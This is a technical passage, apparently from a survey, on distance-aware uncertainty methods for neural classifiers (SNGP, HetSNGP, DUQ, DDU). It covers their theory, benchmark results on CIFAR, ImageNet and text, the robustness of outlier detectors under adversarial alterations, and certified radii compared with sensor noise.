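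SNGP's formal definition of distance awareness requires uncertainty to rise with the average distance to the training data. Strictly, even a Gaussian process doesn't meet this definition. If half of the training points are at −5 on a line and half at 5, the points 0 and 5 have the same average distance, 5, but the Gaussian process's variance is almost 1 at 0 and almost 0 at 5. Its variance depends on whether there are training points nearby, which is the more useful property.

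### Residual blocks and the two-sided distance bound

An ordinary classifier can lose information about how far an input is from the training data in two places. Its last layer bases confidence on how far the features lie from the boundaries between classes, so confidence can be high far from the data. Its earlier layers can also give different inputs the same features, which is called feature collapse, because training doesn't reward preserving differences that are irrelevant to the known classes. If the vehicle classifier's features describe only the tracks and the hull, a tracked harvester may get the same features as a tank, and no output layer can then tell them apart.

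SNGP addresses feature collapse in networks made of residual blocks, which add a learned branch g to their input:

$$h(x) = x + g(x).$$

Suppose g has Lipschitz constant α, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than the factor α. The branch can then move two inputs toward or away from each other by at most α times their distance, so

$$(1-\alpha)\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\|x-x'\|.$$

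Over n blocks, the factors become $(1-\alpha)^n$ and $(1+\alpha)^n$. For α below 1, the lower factor is positive, so different inputs keep different features. For ten blocks, the limits are:

| α | Smallest possible factor | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 |

At α = 0.9, one distance may shrink by a factor of 10¹⁰ while another grows by a factor of about 600. This rules out complete collapse but does not ensure that nearby inputs stay close together and distant inputs stay far apart. A small α preserves distances much better, but each block then does little more than copy its input, so the network cannot learn much.

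The theorem also assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input. Image classifiers usually reduce the number of dimensions, so they must lose some distances entirely. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation impossible in practice and probably undesirable, and aim to preserve distances approximately.

The bound applies to Euclidean distance between images, while an operator cares about differences in content. A second theorem in the 2022 paper covers any other well-defined distance, but the constants worsen by the factor by which that distance differs from Euclidean distance. The guarantee is therefore weak for a harvester and a tank if they differ greatly in content but little in pixels.

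### Power iteration and weight rescaling

A layer with weight matrix W followed by a ReLU stretches distances by at most the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalization estimates this norm at every training step and scales the weights down if it exceeds a chosen bound c:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W \quad \text{if } \hat\lambda > c.$$

The estimate $\hat\lambda$ comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and its transpose. Suppose W stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular direction by 1, and the vector starts with equal parts of both. The parts are in the ratio 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two, so the vector turns toward the direction that W stretches most. After one round, W stretches the vector by 2.98, close to the maximum of 3. With this estimate and c = 0.9, the layer would multiply its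 weights by 0.9/2.98, or about 0.30.

One round per training step is usually enough, since the weights change slowly and each step can start from the previous step's vector. The estimate never exceeds the true norm, so the true norm can end up slightly above c.

The distance theorem requires branches with a Lipschitz constant below 1, but Liu and colleagues found that convolutional layers needed a larger c to keep their accuracy. They recommend the smallest c that preserves accuracy, and used 6.0 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

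With c = 6.0, the lower bound no longer follows. Even a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows the branch g(x) = −x, which makes the residual block x + g(x) map every input to zero. The factor in the upper bound for ten blocks becomes 7¹⁰, about 280 million, even if each branch has only one layer. Batch normalization can rescale a layer further, and the method does not control the norm of a convolution precisely.

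None of the image, text or genomics models in the 2022 paper meets the theorem's conditions, so only experiments can support the claim that they preserve distances. The genomics model used c = 10 and had no residual blocks. For text, Liu and colleagues normalized only one layer (with c = 0.95) after a pretrained BERT language model, because they judged that BERT's features already preserved distances well enough.

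### Random Fourier features

To avoid the N³ computation, SNGP approximates the kernel with D random features. If h is the network's feature vector, they are

$$\phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Ah+b).$$

The entries of the matrix A are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and those of b are random angles between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed during training. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 random features for images.

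The product of two such cosines splits into a part that depends only on h − h′ and a part that contains a random angle. The second part averages to zero. The average of the first over the normal draws is exactly the radial basis function kernel, so

$$\phi(h)^\top\phi(h') \approx \exp\Big(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2}\Big).$$

The Gaussian process then becomes an ordinary linear layer on top of the random features, whose logit for class k is $\phi(h)^\top\beta_k$. Gradient descent fits the weights $\beta_k$ together with the rest of the network, minimizing the usual classification loss plus a small penalty on the norm of $\beta_k$.

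### Laplace approximation of the posterior

Training gives a single best set of output weights, but computing the variance requires a distribution over them. The Laplace approximation uses a normal distribution centered on the best weights, with its width set by the curvature of the training loss. When the loss is sharply curved, small changes to the weights increase it substantially, so the distribution is narrow.

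For many classes, SNGP uses one covariance matrix Σ for all of them:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top, \qquad v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the random feature vector of training image $i$, and $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence on that image. Each image makes the model more certain in the direction of its own features. SNGP can add up these contributions during the last pass through the training data. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes SNGP's output as a normal distribution over the logits with the same variance for every class.

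Because of the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$, a network that is almost certain about its training images can have nearly as much variance near them as far away. If all 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class had the same features, the variance at that point would be 1/(1 + 5,000 p(1 − p)), which is 0.02 for p = 0.99 but 0.67 for p = 0.9999.

### Adjusting the logits

The last step combines mean and variance. One option is to draw random logits from the normal distribution and average their softmax outputs, which is cheap because the network runs only once. The other, which the 2022 experiments used, is a closed formula:

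$$p(y|x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right).$$

Liu and colleagues found that the two performed similarly. The formula divides all logits by the same number, so it doesn't change the predicted label.

With variance 1, the divisor is 1.18, so each logit shrinks by only 15%. If the logit for "tank" is 5 higher than the logits of nine other classes, which are all equal, confidence falls from 94% to 88%. Reducing that difference to 0.5 would take a variance of about 250. Confidence can be low at unit variance only if the mean logits also shrink, as they do in an exact Gaussian process.

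A tunable amplitude σ multiplies the random features, so the variance far from the training data grows with σ². Using validation data, Liu and colleagues chose σ = 20 for CIFAR-10, which allows a large adjustment, and σ = 0.001 for genomics, which makes the adjustment negligible. They report that σ mainly affects calibration and has little effect on outlier detection.

### Does confidence become uniform far away?

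The 2022 paper proves that if the network preserves distance and the kernel is exact, SNGP's prediction approaches the uniform distribution, exactly or very nearly, as the distance from the training data grows without limit. In that limit, the Gaussian process's mean and variance return to their prior values.

The exact kernel is practically zero for two distant points, but the approximation with 1,024 random features typically misses zero by about 1/32, or 0.03. With σ = 1, the magnitude of a mean logit far from the data is typically about 1/32 of the length of its weight vector. A vector of length 20 gives logits of around 0.6 and low confidence, while a vector of length 200 gives logits of around 6 and usually high confidence. The penalty on the weights favors short vectors, but no theorem in the paper limits their length.

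The variance may also fail to recover fully far from the training images, where the random feature vector points in an essentially random direction. If the training images have fixed half of the 1,024 directions precisely, the variance at remote inputs averages only about 0.5.

The confidence of the approximate head cannot converge to 1/K along a straight line in feature space unless it is constant along that line. This is because each random feature is a cosine, and a finite combination of cosines has no limit at infinity unless it is constant. In a one-dimensional test, Liu and colleagues found that the random-feature version closely followed an exact Gaussian process but added periodic fluctuations. The theorem about behavior at infinity therefore holds for the idealized model but does not extend to the implemented classifier.

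At moderate distances, the approximation can still work well. In two-dimensional tests with 500 training points per class, SNGP's uncertainty looked much like that of an exact Gaussian process. Ensembles and dropout networks were uncertain only near the class boundary and remained confident about outliers far from the data. A network with the Gaussian process head but no spectral normalization had much the same problem. These tests are the most direct evidence that SNGP can be distance-aware, but they cover only two-dimensional inputs.

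### Results on images and text

Liu and colleagues compared SNGP with a plain network, with dropout (averaging ten runs, each with randomly chosen units switched off) and with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the text task, models sort chatbot requests into 150 known purposes, and requests outside those purposes serve as outliers.

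| Known data | Model | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | AUC by outlier type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 95.8% | 0.028 | 94.6 (house numbers), 89.3 (CIFAR-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 96.0, 90.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 95.7% | 0.013 | 93.4, 90.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 94.7, 91.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 80.4% | 0.107 | 79.9 (house numbers), 79.5 (CIFAR-10) |
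| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3% | 0.030 | 84.6, 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 80.2% | 0.031 | 80.0, 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 82.5% | 0.041 | 81.2, 81.4 |
| Chatbot requests | Plain | 96.5% | 0.024 | 89.7 (other requests) |
| Chatbot requests | SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 96.9 |
| Chatbot requests | Dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 93.8 |
| Chatbot requests | Ensemble | 97.5% | 0.013 | 96.4 |

SNGP loses almost no clean accuracy. It helps most with text and with house numbers, which look quite unlike the known images. On outliers that resemble the known classes, which are closer to the harvester problem, it gains less than one point over the plain network, and the ensemble does better. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), reports that SNGP matches an ensemble's calibration and outlier detection, which slightly overstates its performance on these harder outliers.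 The survey also notes that SNGP does not capture the disagreement between separately trained networks.

Calibration improved more clearly, especially on images altered by noise, blur and the like. For CIFAR-100, calibration error on such images fell from 0.258 to 0.060, compared with 0.146 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, SNGP's accuracy was 76.1%, against 76.2% for the plain network, and calibration error on unaltered images fell from 0.032 to 0.013.

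Most of the gain on images comes from the Gaussian process head. Without spectral normalization, the CIFAR-10 model had AUCs of 96.4 and 90.2, at least as high as those of full SNGP. The 2020 paper had reported a larger benefit from spectral normalization, but it used a different detection score and performance measure. For chatbot requests, adding spectral normalization to the Gaussian process head raised the AUC from 94.1 to 96.9, although it constrained only one layer. Every model had difficulty with the DNA of unknown bacteria. SNGP reached 67.2, compared with 64.0 for the plain network and 67.1 for an ensemble of five.

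Changing the score can matter as much as changing the model. The Dempster–Shafer score, $K/(K+\sum_k e^{f_k})$, uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. For SNGP trained on CIFAR-100, switching to this score raised the AUC for detecting house numbers from 84.6 to 89.4 but lowered the AUC for detecting CIFAR-10 images from 79.8 to 78.4. The plain network reached 80.4 on CIFAR-10 with the same score, so SNGP had no advantage there.

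SNGP combines well with other techniques. An ensemble of ten SNGP models trained on CIFAR-10 detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUC of 92.0. A plain network trained with AugMix, which systematically alters the training images, had an AUC of 92.3, and adding SNGP raised it to 92.5.

Liu and colleagues measured running time in 2020, in milliseconds per example:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Chatbot requests |
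|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 3.9 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| SNGP | 6.3 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 27.1 | 46.8 | 85.6 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 84.5 |

SNGP took 33% to 67% longer than the plain network, so the claim that it matches the speed of a single network is only roughly right. It was still four to seven times faster than dropout or the ensemble.

### No bound over a neighborhood

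SNGP gives no certificate for altered outliers, because each variance estimate applies only to the input where it is computed. The 2022 tables include corrupted images but no AUCs under attack, so they don't show how SNGP would compare with ProoD or GOOD under attack.

The upper distance bound could in principle lead to a certificate, because it limits how far an alteration can move the features. But with ten blocks at α = 0.9, the bound allows an alteration of Euclidean length 0.55 (0.01 at every pixel value) to move the features by up to 0.55 × 613 ≈ 340, while the kernel is already close to zero at a distance of 3. The bound therefore wouldn't rule out a move of the harvester's features from far outside the training data to the middle of the tanks' features. With c = 6.0, the bound would be far looser.

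### Label noise and recent applications

Some inputs are uncertain even though they are familiar. Two similar types of tank may be hard to distinguish in a distant photograph, and people labeling the training data will sometimes confuse them. Fortuin, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, extended SNGP to cover this case. Their model, HetSNGP, adds random noise to the Gaussian process logits:

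$$u(x) = f(x) + \varepsilon(x), \qquad \varepsilon(x) \sim \mathcal N\big(0, S(x)\big).$$

The network learns the covariance matrix S(x) for each input, so the noise can be large and correlated across the logits of two easily confused tanks. The Gaussian process f still accounts for uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Fortuin and colleagues report that HetSNGP generally matches SNGP's performance on outliers and outperforms the other methods they compared on several sets of corrupted or unusual images.

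*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* (2025) turns CoverNet, a network that predicts a vehicle's path by choosing among candidate trajectories, into a HetSNGP model. The known classes are possible movements instead of types of object, so an outlier is an unfamiliar traffic situation.

*Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) uses HetSNGP to predict the region in which particles circulating in an accelerator remain stable. It describes the random-feature layer as ensuring distance awareness, which is a stronger claim than the theory supports. The network's blocks also apply batch normalization after the spectrally normalized weights, which can undo the limit on how much each layer stretches distances.

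*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP separately on images of white blood cells and amyloid plaques, then tested it on other image collections. SNGP separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than a plain network. It is unclear whether anyone has tested SNGP on radar, infrared or lidar images, where distances between raw measurements may relate to content quite differently than in photographs.

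## DUQ and DDU, tests of whether distance preservation helps

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) score an input by how far its features lie from those of the training data. Like SNGP, they are vulnerable to feature collapse, in which a network gives an outlier the same features as a known class. Both methods therefore constrain the network to keep the features of different inputs apart. Later experiments give reason to doubt that this constraint is what makes the methods work.

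### Why classifiers discard useful differences

A small example in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) shows how feature collapse arises. Each input has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$. The best classifier ignores $x_2$, so it treats the input (1, 1000) like (1, 0), even though an $x_2$ of 1000 is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

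The labels alone aren't enough to decide whether a detector should reject this input, because the answer depends on what $x_2$ means. A value of 1,000 is alarming if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the classifier should ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet.

A detector that uses only a network's features can miss an unfamiliar input, because the input may still produce familiar features. A distance constraint is meant to reduce this problem by making the network keep more information about the input than it needs to predict the labels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that this can make accurate classification harder.

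### DUQ: class centroids and a gradient penalty

DUQ replaces the softmax layer with one kernel value per class:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here f(x) is the feature vector, $W_c$ is a learned matrix for class c, and $e_c$ is the class centroid, an n-coordinate running average of that class's transformed features. The model predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) gives the uncertainty as 1 minus that value. With σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 0.1 per coordinate gives a kernel value of 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.011. The kernel values need not sum to one, so all ten can be near zero for a harvester.

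Training pulls each image's features toward the correct centroid and away from the others. This places no direct limit on where outliers end up, so DUQ adds a gradient penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2.$$

The penalty discourages slopes above 1, which make the output unstable, and slopes below 1, which could indicate collapse. In a two-dimensional test, penalizing only steep slopes left DUQ confident in regions far from the data.

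Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The sum of the kernel values is a single number, so at any image it has only one direction of steepest change. For a CIFAR image, the penalty does nothing to preserve differences in the 3,071 directions perpendicular to that one.

It still helped considerably when CIFAR-10 was the known data and house numbers were the outliers:

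| Model | Clean accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 94.1% | 90.6 |
| DUQ without penalty | 94.2% | 86.1 |
| DUQ with penalty (λ = 0.5) | 93.2% | 92.7 |

An ensemble of five networks had an AUC of 93.3. The penalty's gain of 6.6 points is the best result for a distance constraint in these experiments, but the penalty also lowered accuracy by one point and increased training time from 27 to 103 seconds per epoch.

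In a second test, however, with pictures of clothing as the known data and handwritten digits as outliers, nearly all of DUQ's improvement over an ordinary classifier came from the kernel layer. The AUC was 84.3 for the ordinary classifier, 94.8 for DUQ without the penalty and 95.5 with the best penalty weight. With the penalty weight λ set to 0.5, it was 93.2, lower than without the penalty.

DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100 and blamed noisy centroids. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) instead attributes the problem to the gradient penalty. With spectral normalization in place of the penalty and the other settings carefully tuned, DUQ reached an AUC of 88.7 on house numbers, close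 to DDU's 89.6. But its standard deviation was 6.3 points, compared with 1.6 for DDU.

### DDU: Gaussian densities fitted after training

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether a distance-preserving network needs a special output layer at all. DDU keeps the ordinary softmax classifier and trains it with residual connections and spectral normalization. One further pass through the training data then gives the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class's features, and the detection score is the density

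$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c), \qquad z=f(x),$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in class c. CCU also uses Gaussian densities, but it fits them to the images themselves.

DDU treats an input with low density as unfamiliar. For familiar inputs, it uses the entropy of the softmax output to measure ambiguity between classes. Separate scores help with a distant photograph that could show either of two similar tanks. DUQ may place the photograph's features between two centroids and far from both, which makes it look like an outlier. DDU can give it a high density and a high entropy, which marks it as familiar but ambiguous.

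Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on digit images, many of them ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the outliers. DDU's density had an AUC of 99.9. The softmax entropy of the same network reached only 83.0 because both clothing and ambiguous digits could have high entropy.

In their main comparison, they averaged AUCs over 25 runs with the same type of residual network:

| Known data | Model | Clean accuracy | House numbers | TinyImageNet |
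|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier | 96.0% | 94.4 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDU | 96.0% | 97.9 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of 5 | 96.6% | 97.7 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary classifier | 80.3% | 77.4 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.0% | 85.7 | 78.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | DDU | 81.0% | 87.5 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of 5 | 82.8% | 79.5 | 83.0 |

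DDU beat both more complicated distance-aware methods without losing accuracy. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers, its lead was much smaller (91.3 against 91.1 for SNGP), and the ensemble reached 92.1. On ImageNet-O, a difficult collection of outliers for ImageNet classifiers, DDU's AUC was 59.4, which is clearly better than chance but still poor. Softmax entropy scored 50.7.

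### Removing spectral normalization

Mukhoti and colleagues also fitted the Gaussian densities to networks trained without spectral normalization. VGG-16, the second network in the table, has no residual connections, so spectral normalization cannot give it a lower bound on distances.

| Network and known data | Outliers | AUC without normalization | AUC with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.1 | 97.9 |
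| Residual, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 78.1 | 83.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.3 | 89.6 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 86.6 | 86.4 |

Spectral normalization helped the residual network in three of the four tests, but only one gain was large. On CIFAR-10, DDU kept most of its advantage over softmax entropy without spectral normalization, so the density score mattered more. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization, because they make a network sensitive to changes in its input. VGG-16's lower scores are consistent with this, but VGG-16 is also less accurate than the residual network and differs from it in other ways.

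Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, found no benefit from spectral normalization in their own detection tests on CIFAR-10. Two of them, van Amersfoort and Gal, had also worked on both DUQ and DDU. They varied the limit on how much each residual branch may stretch distances:

| Limit | Clean accuracy | AUC, house numbers | AUC, CIFAR-100 images |
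|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.54% | 93.5 | 86.9 |
| 3.0 | 95.75% | 94.1 | 89.7 |
| 6.0 | 95.54% | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| None | 95.49% | 95.6 | 90.2 |

The network without a limit had the highest average AUC on both outlier collections. A limit of 0.9 is the only setting shown that satisfies the condition for a lower distance bound, and it gave the worst result on CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble the known classes. The loss of 3.3 points there is several times larger than the variation between runs, but the differences on house numbers are comparable to that variation.

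### Which distances survive

Smith and colleagues also prove that a function cannot satisfy a two-sided distance bound if its output has fewer dimensions than its input. The usual justification for SNGP and DDU therefore fails for standard image classifiers, whatever limit their designers choose.

These classifiers shrink an image in several steps, for example by keeping every second pixel in each direction. Doing this to an image of alternating black and white columns leaves a plain black or white image, but broad shapes survive. Smith and colleagues therefore ask only whether the network preserves coarse differences.

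Let H remove fine detail from an image or feature map. Consider a residual block h(x) = x + g(x) whose branch g has a Lipschitz constant L below 1. If coarse detail dominates the difference between two inputs at every stage of the branch, then

$$\|H(h(x))-H(h(x'))\| \ge (1-L)\,\|H(x)-H(x')\|.$$

With L = 0.5, for example, a block preserves at least half of the coarse distance. This may be enough to keep a harvester distinct from a tank, since the two usually differ in overall outline. The result doesn't cover differences that are only in fine texture.

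The theorem assumes that coarse detail dominates the difference between inputs, but on CIFAR-10 this was true for only 66% of the image pairs tested, and for under 20% at some later layers. However, the theorem's key step, that the branch shrinks coarse differences, held for practically every pair in every block, even in networks without spectral normalization. These networks apparently learned to preserve coarse differences without the constraint, which would explain why adding it did not improve detection.

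The constraint had a clearer effect on handwritten digits. The key step held for 60% of pairs in the first block without spectral normalization and for all pairs with a limit of 0.9. But the AUC on pictures of clothing was about 99.98 either way, so preserving distances better made no practical difference.

### Corrupted images and simulated driving

A photograph of a tank in fog differs from the training images, but the label "tank" may still be right. An operator needs to know whether to trust the label. Postels and colleagues tested how well uncertainty distinguishes correct predictions from errors as conditions get worse. They call this calibration, although their measure depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores. The table gives the probability, in percent, that a correct prediction has lower uncertainty than an incorrect one.

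| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
| Dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | – | – | – |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

The corruptions were 15 kinds of noise, blur and similar changes at five levels of severity. For the driving test, Postels and colleagues trained networks on midday scenes from a simulator, then lowered the sun to 5 degrees below the horizon and added increasingly heavy rain. In both tests with street scenes, the networks classified every pixel.

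DDU did worst on both CIFAR datasets and fell below chance in the driving test. SNGP did much better, probably because its uncertainty comes from its class probabilities. In the driving test, SNGP was 0.1 points behind softmax entropy, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, because Mukhoti and colleagues designed the density to measure familiarity and recommend softmax entropy for ambiguity. In their tests, DDU's density distinguished corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones well. A low density can correctly indicate that the foggy photograph is unusual without showing whether the classifier's label is wrong. An operator who sends the lowest-density images to a person may therefore send many that the classifier labeled correctly and miss many of its errors.

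Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the constraints for digit classifiers and tested them on rotated digits. DUQ's ordering of correct and incorrect predictions tended to get worse as the gradient penalty got stronger (a correlation of −0.83). Only MIR, which trains the network to reconstruct its input, clearly benefited from stronger regularization. MIR preserves information without tying it to a particular distance. Postels and colleagues suspect that the Euclidean distance the other methods use means little for images.

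### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) fits Gaussian densities to features from intermediate layers and treats spectral normalization as optional. Using intermediate layers could avoid some feature collapse without constraining the network, because they may still contain differences that the last layer discards.

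Changing the output layer can also improve SNGP without changing how the network treats distances. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* replaces softmax with a function applied to each logit separately, followed by division by the sum. With the logistic function s, a mean logit $\mu_c$ and a variance v shared by all classes, the probability is approximately

$$p_c \approx \frac{s\big(\mu_c/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)}{\sum_l s\big(\mu_l/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)}.$$

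If the logit for "tank" is 3 and the other nine are −5, confidence is 94% at v = 0 and 18% at v = 100. For SNGP and two related types of model, the new output functions gave better uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet than averaging random softmax outputs. This is evidence for a better output layer, but it does not show whether spectral normalization is useful.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, using the same type of residual network. Ensembles and CreRL, which represents uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, were among the methods that clearly beat a plain network at detecting textures and unfamiliar plants and animals. PostNet, which learns a density for each class in feature space, was among the worst. A density in feature space therefore does not guarantee good detection, although PostNet is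 trained very differently from DDU.

The plain network did much better at rejecting inputs it was likely to misclassify. Hofman and colleagues describe it as highly competitive on this task, while PostNet consistently did worse. As in the driving test, a method's success at recognizing unfamiliar inputs poorly predicted its success at recognizing errors.

### Attacks on distance-aware scores

The main experiments in the DUQ and DDU papers, like those in the SNGP paper, do not include attacks that alter outliers to make them look familiar. The closest evidence is on PostNet, one of the density-based models that Kopetzki and colleagues attacked and found not to be robust.

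Smith and colleagues searched for feature collapse. Starting from a CIFAR-10 image, their algorithm took many small steps in directions that changed the features as little as possible. The final image was a Euclidean distance of about 4.47 from the original. The features moved by 0.89 with a spectral normalization limit of 0.9 on each branch, 0.75 with a limit of 3.0, and 0.67 without spectral normalization. The constraint made collapse somewhat harder to produce but did not prevent it.

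This search moves away from an image while keeping the features almost fixed, whereas someone attacking a detector would start from an image of a harvester and move its features toward those of tanks. The search still shows that large changes to an image can have almost no effect on a detector that uses only features.

An attack on DUQ's kernel value could fail because of rounding. At σ = 0.1, a typical difference of 1.5 per coordinate from the nearest centroid gives a kernel value of about $10^{-49}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so the attack would stop immediately and DUQ would appear robust, as ATOM did in its original tests. An attack that reduces the distance to the centroid directly would avoid this problem.

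An upper Lipschitz bound could provide a certificate instead. Suppose the features $W_c f(x)$ never move by more than M times the Euclidean length of an alteration. If the harvester starts at distance $D_c$ from the centroid of class c, an alteration of length r can reduce that distance to no less than $D_c - Mr$. Hence

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le r} K_c(x') \le \exp\left(-\frac{\max(D_c-Mr,\,0)^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

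The CIFAR-10 version of DUQ has n = 512 and σ = 0.1. If the harvester differs from the nearest centroid by 0.3 per coordinate, $D_c$ is 6.8 and the kernel value is 0.011. For alterations of length up to 0.55, enough to cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.01, the certificate guarantees a kernel value below 0.61 only if M is at most about 8.

A standard bound for a whole network multiplies the largest possible stretch of every block. DUQ's network has eight residual blocks. If each branch had a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, the product would be $1.5^8$, or about 26, which is already too large. With two layers per branch and a limit of 3 per layer, as Mukhoti and colleagues used for DDU, each branch's constant could reach 9 and the product would be $10^8$. The matrices $W_c$ and the batch normalization layers could raise it further.

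The true maximum is probably far smaller, because consecutive blocks rarely stretch the same direction most. The product also has to hold for every possible image, while the certificate concerns only a small ball around one harvester image. Interval bounds use the location of that ball, but they also become loose in deep networks.

DDU has an additional difficulty because its Gaussian densities measure distance relative to the spread of each class's features. If a class's features have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, a change of 0.1 in that direction counts as ten standard deviations. A bound that allows for the worst direction is therefore much looser than a bound on ordinary feature distance.

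Designing the network around a chosen Lipschitz constant can give a tighter bound. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) does this for DUQ, replacing the gradient penalty with a network whose upper and lower distance bounds hold by construction. Median smoothing would be another option, since it can certify any numerical score without a Lipschitz bound on the network. But it would require running the network on many noisy copies of each image, so DUQ and DDU would no longer need only one pass through the network, which is their main practical advantage over ensembles.

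## Sensor noise, motion and radar speckle compared with the certified regions

GOOD, ProoD and DISTRO guarantee low confidence only inside small balls around an outlier's image. How useful this guarantee is depends on how much two images of the same outlier, such as a harvester, differ from each other, and that difference varies with the sensor and the scene.

### Radii in grey levels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 grey levels, so ε = 0.01 allows a change of up to 2.55 levels and ε = 8/255 allows up to 8.

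Suppose a sensor adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one level to the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 color image. Each value stays within 2.55 levels with probability 0.98923, but the certificate applies only if all of them do. The probability of that is

$$0.98923^{3072} \approx 3.5\times10^{-15}.$$

On average, 33 values fall outside the ball. With a radius of 8/255, only about four images in a trillion have any value outside it.

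In practice, the image at the center of the ball is also a noisy photograph, so the difference between two photographs of a motionless harvester has a standard deviation of 1.41 levels. The probability that the second photograph stays within ε = 0.01 of the first drops to about $10^{-99}$. At ε = 8/255, about one pair in 20,000 falls outside the ball. For 95% of pairs to stay inside, the standard deviation of the noise in each photograph must be below 0.42 levels for ε = 0.01 and below 1.3 levels for ε = 8/255.

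In Euclidean distance, the ε = 0.01 ball extends as far as 0.55 from its center, while Franco and colleagues certify a radius of 0.03 for DISTRO at σ = 0.12 and a smoothed confidence of 0.6. The table compares some simple changes to a 32 × 32 color image with these regions.

| Change | Largest change to one value | Euclidean length | Inside ε = 0.01 | Inside 8/255 | Inside ℓ2 radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
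| Rounding to whole grey levels | 0.002 | 0.06 | yes | yes | no |
| Whole image one level brighter | 0.004 | 0.22 | yes | yes | no |
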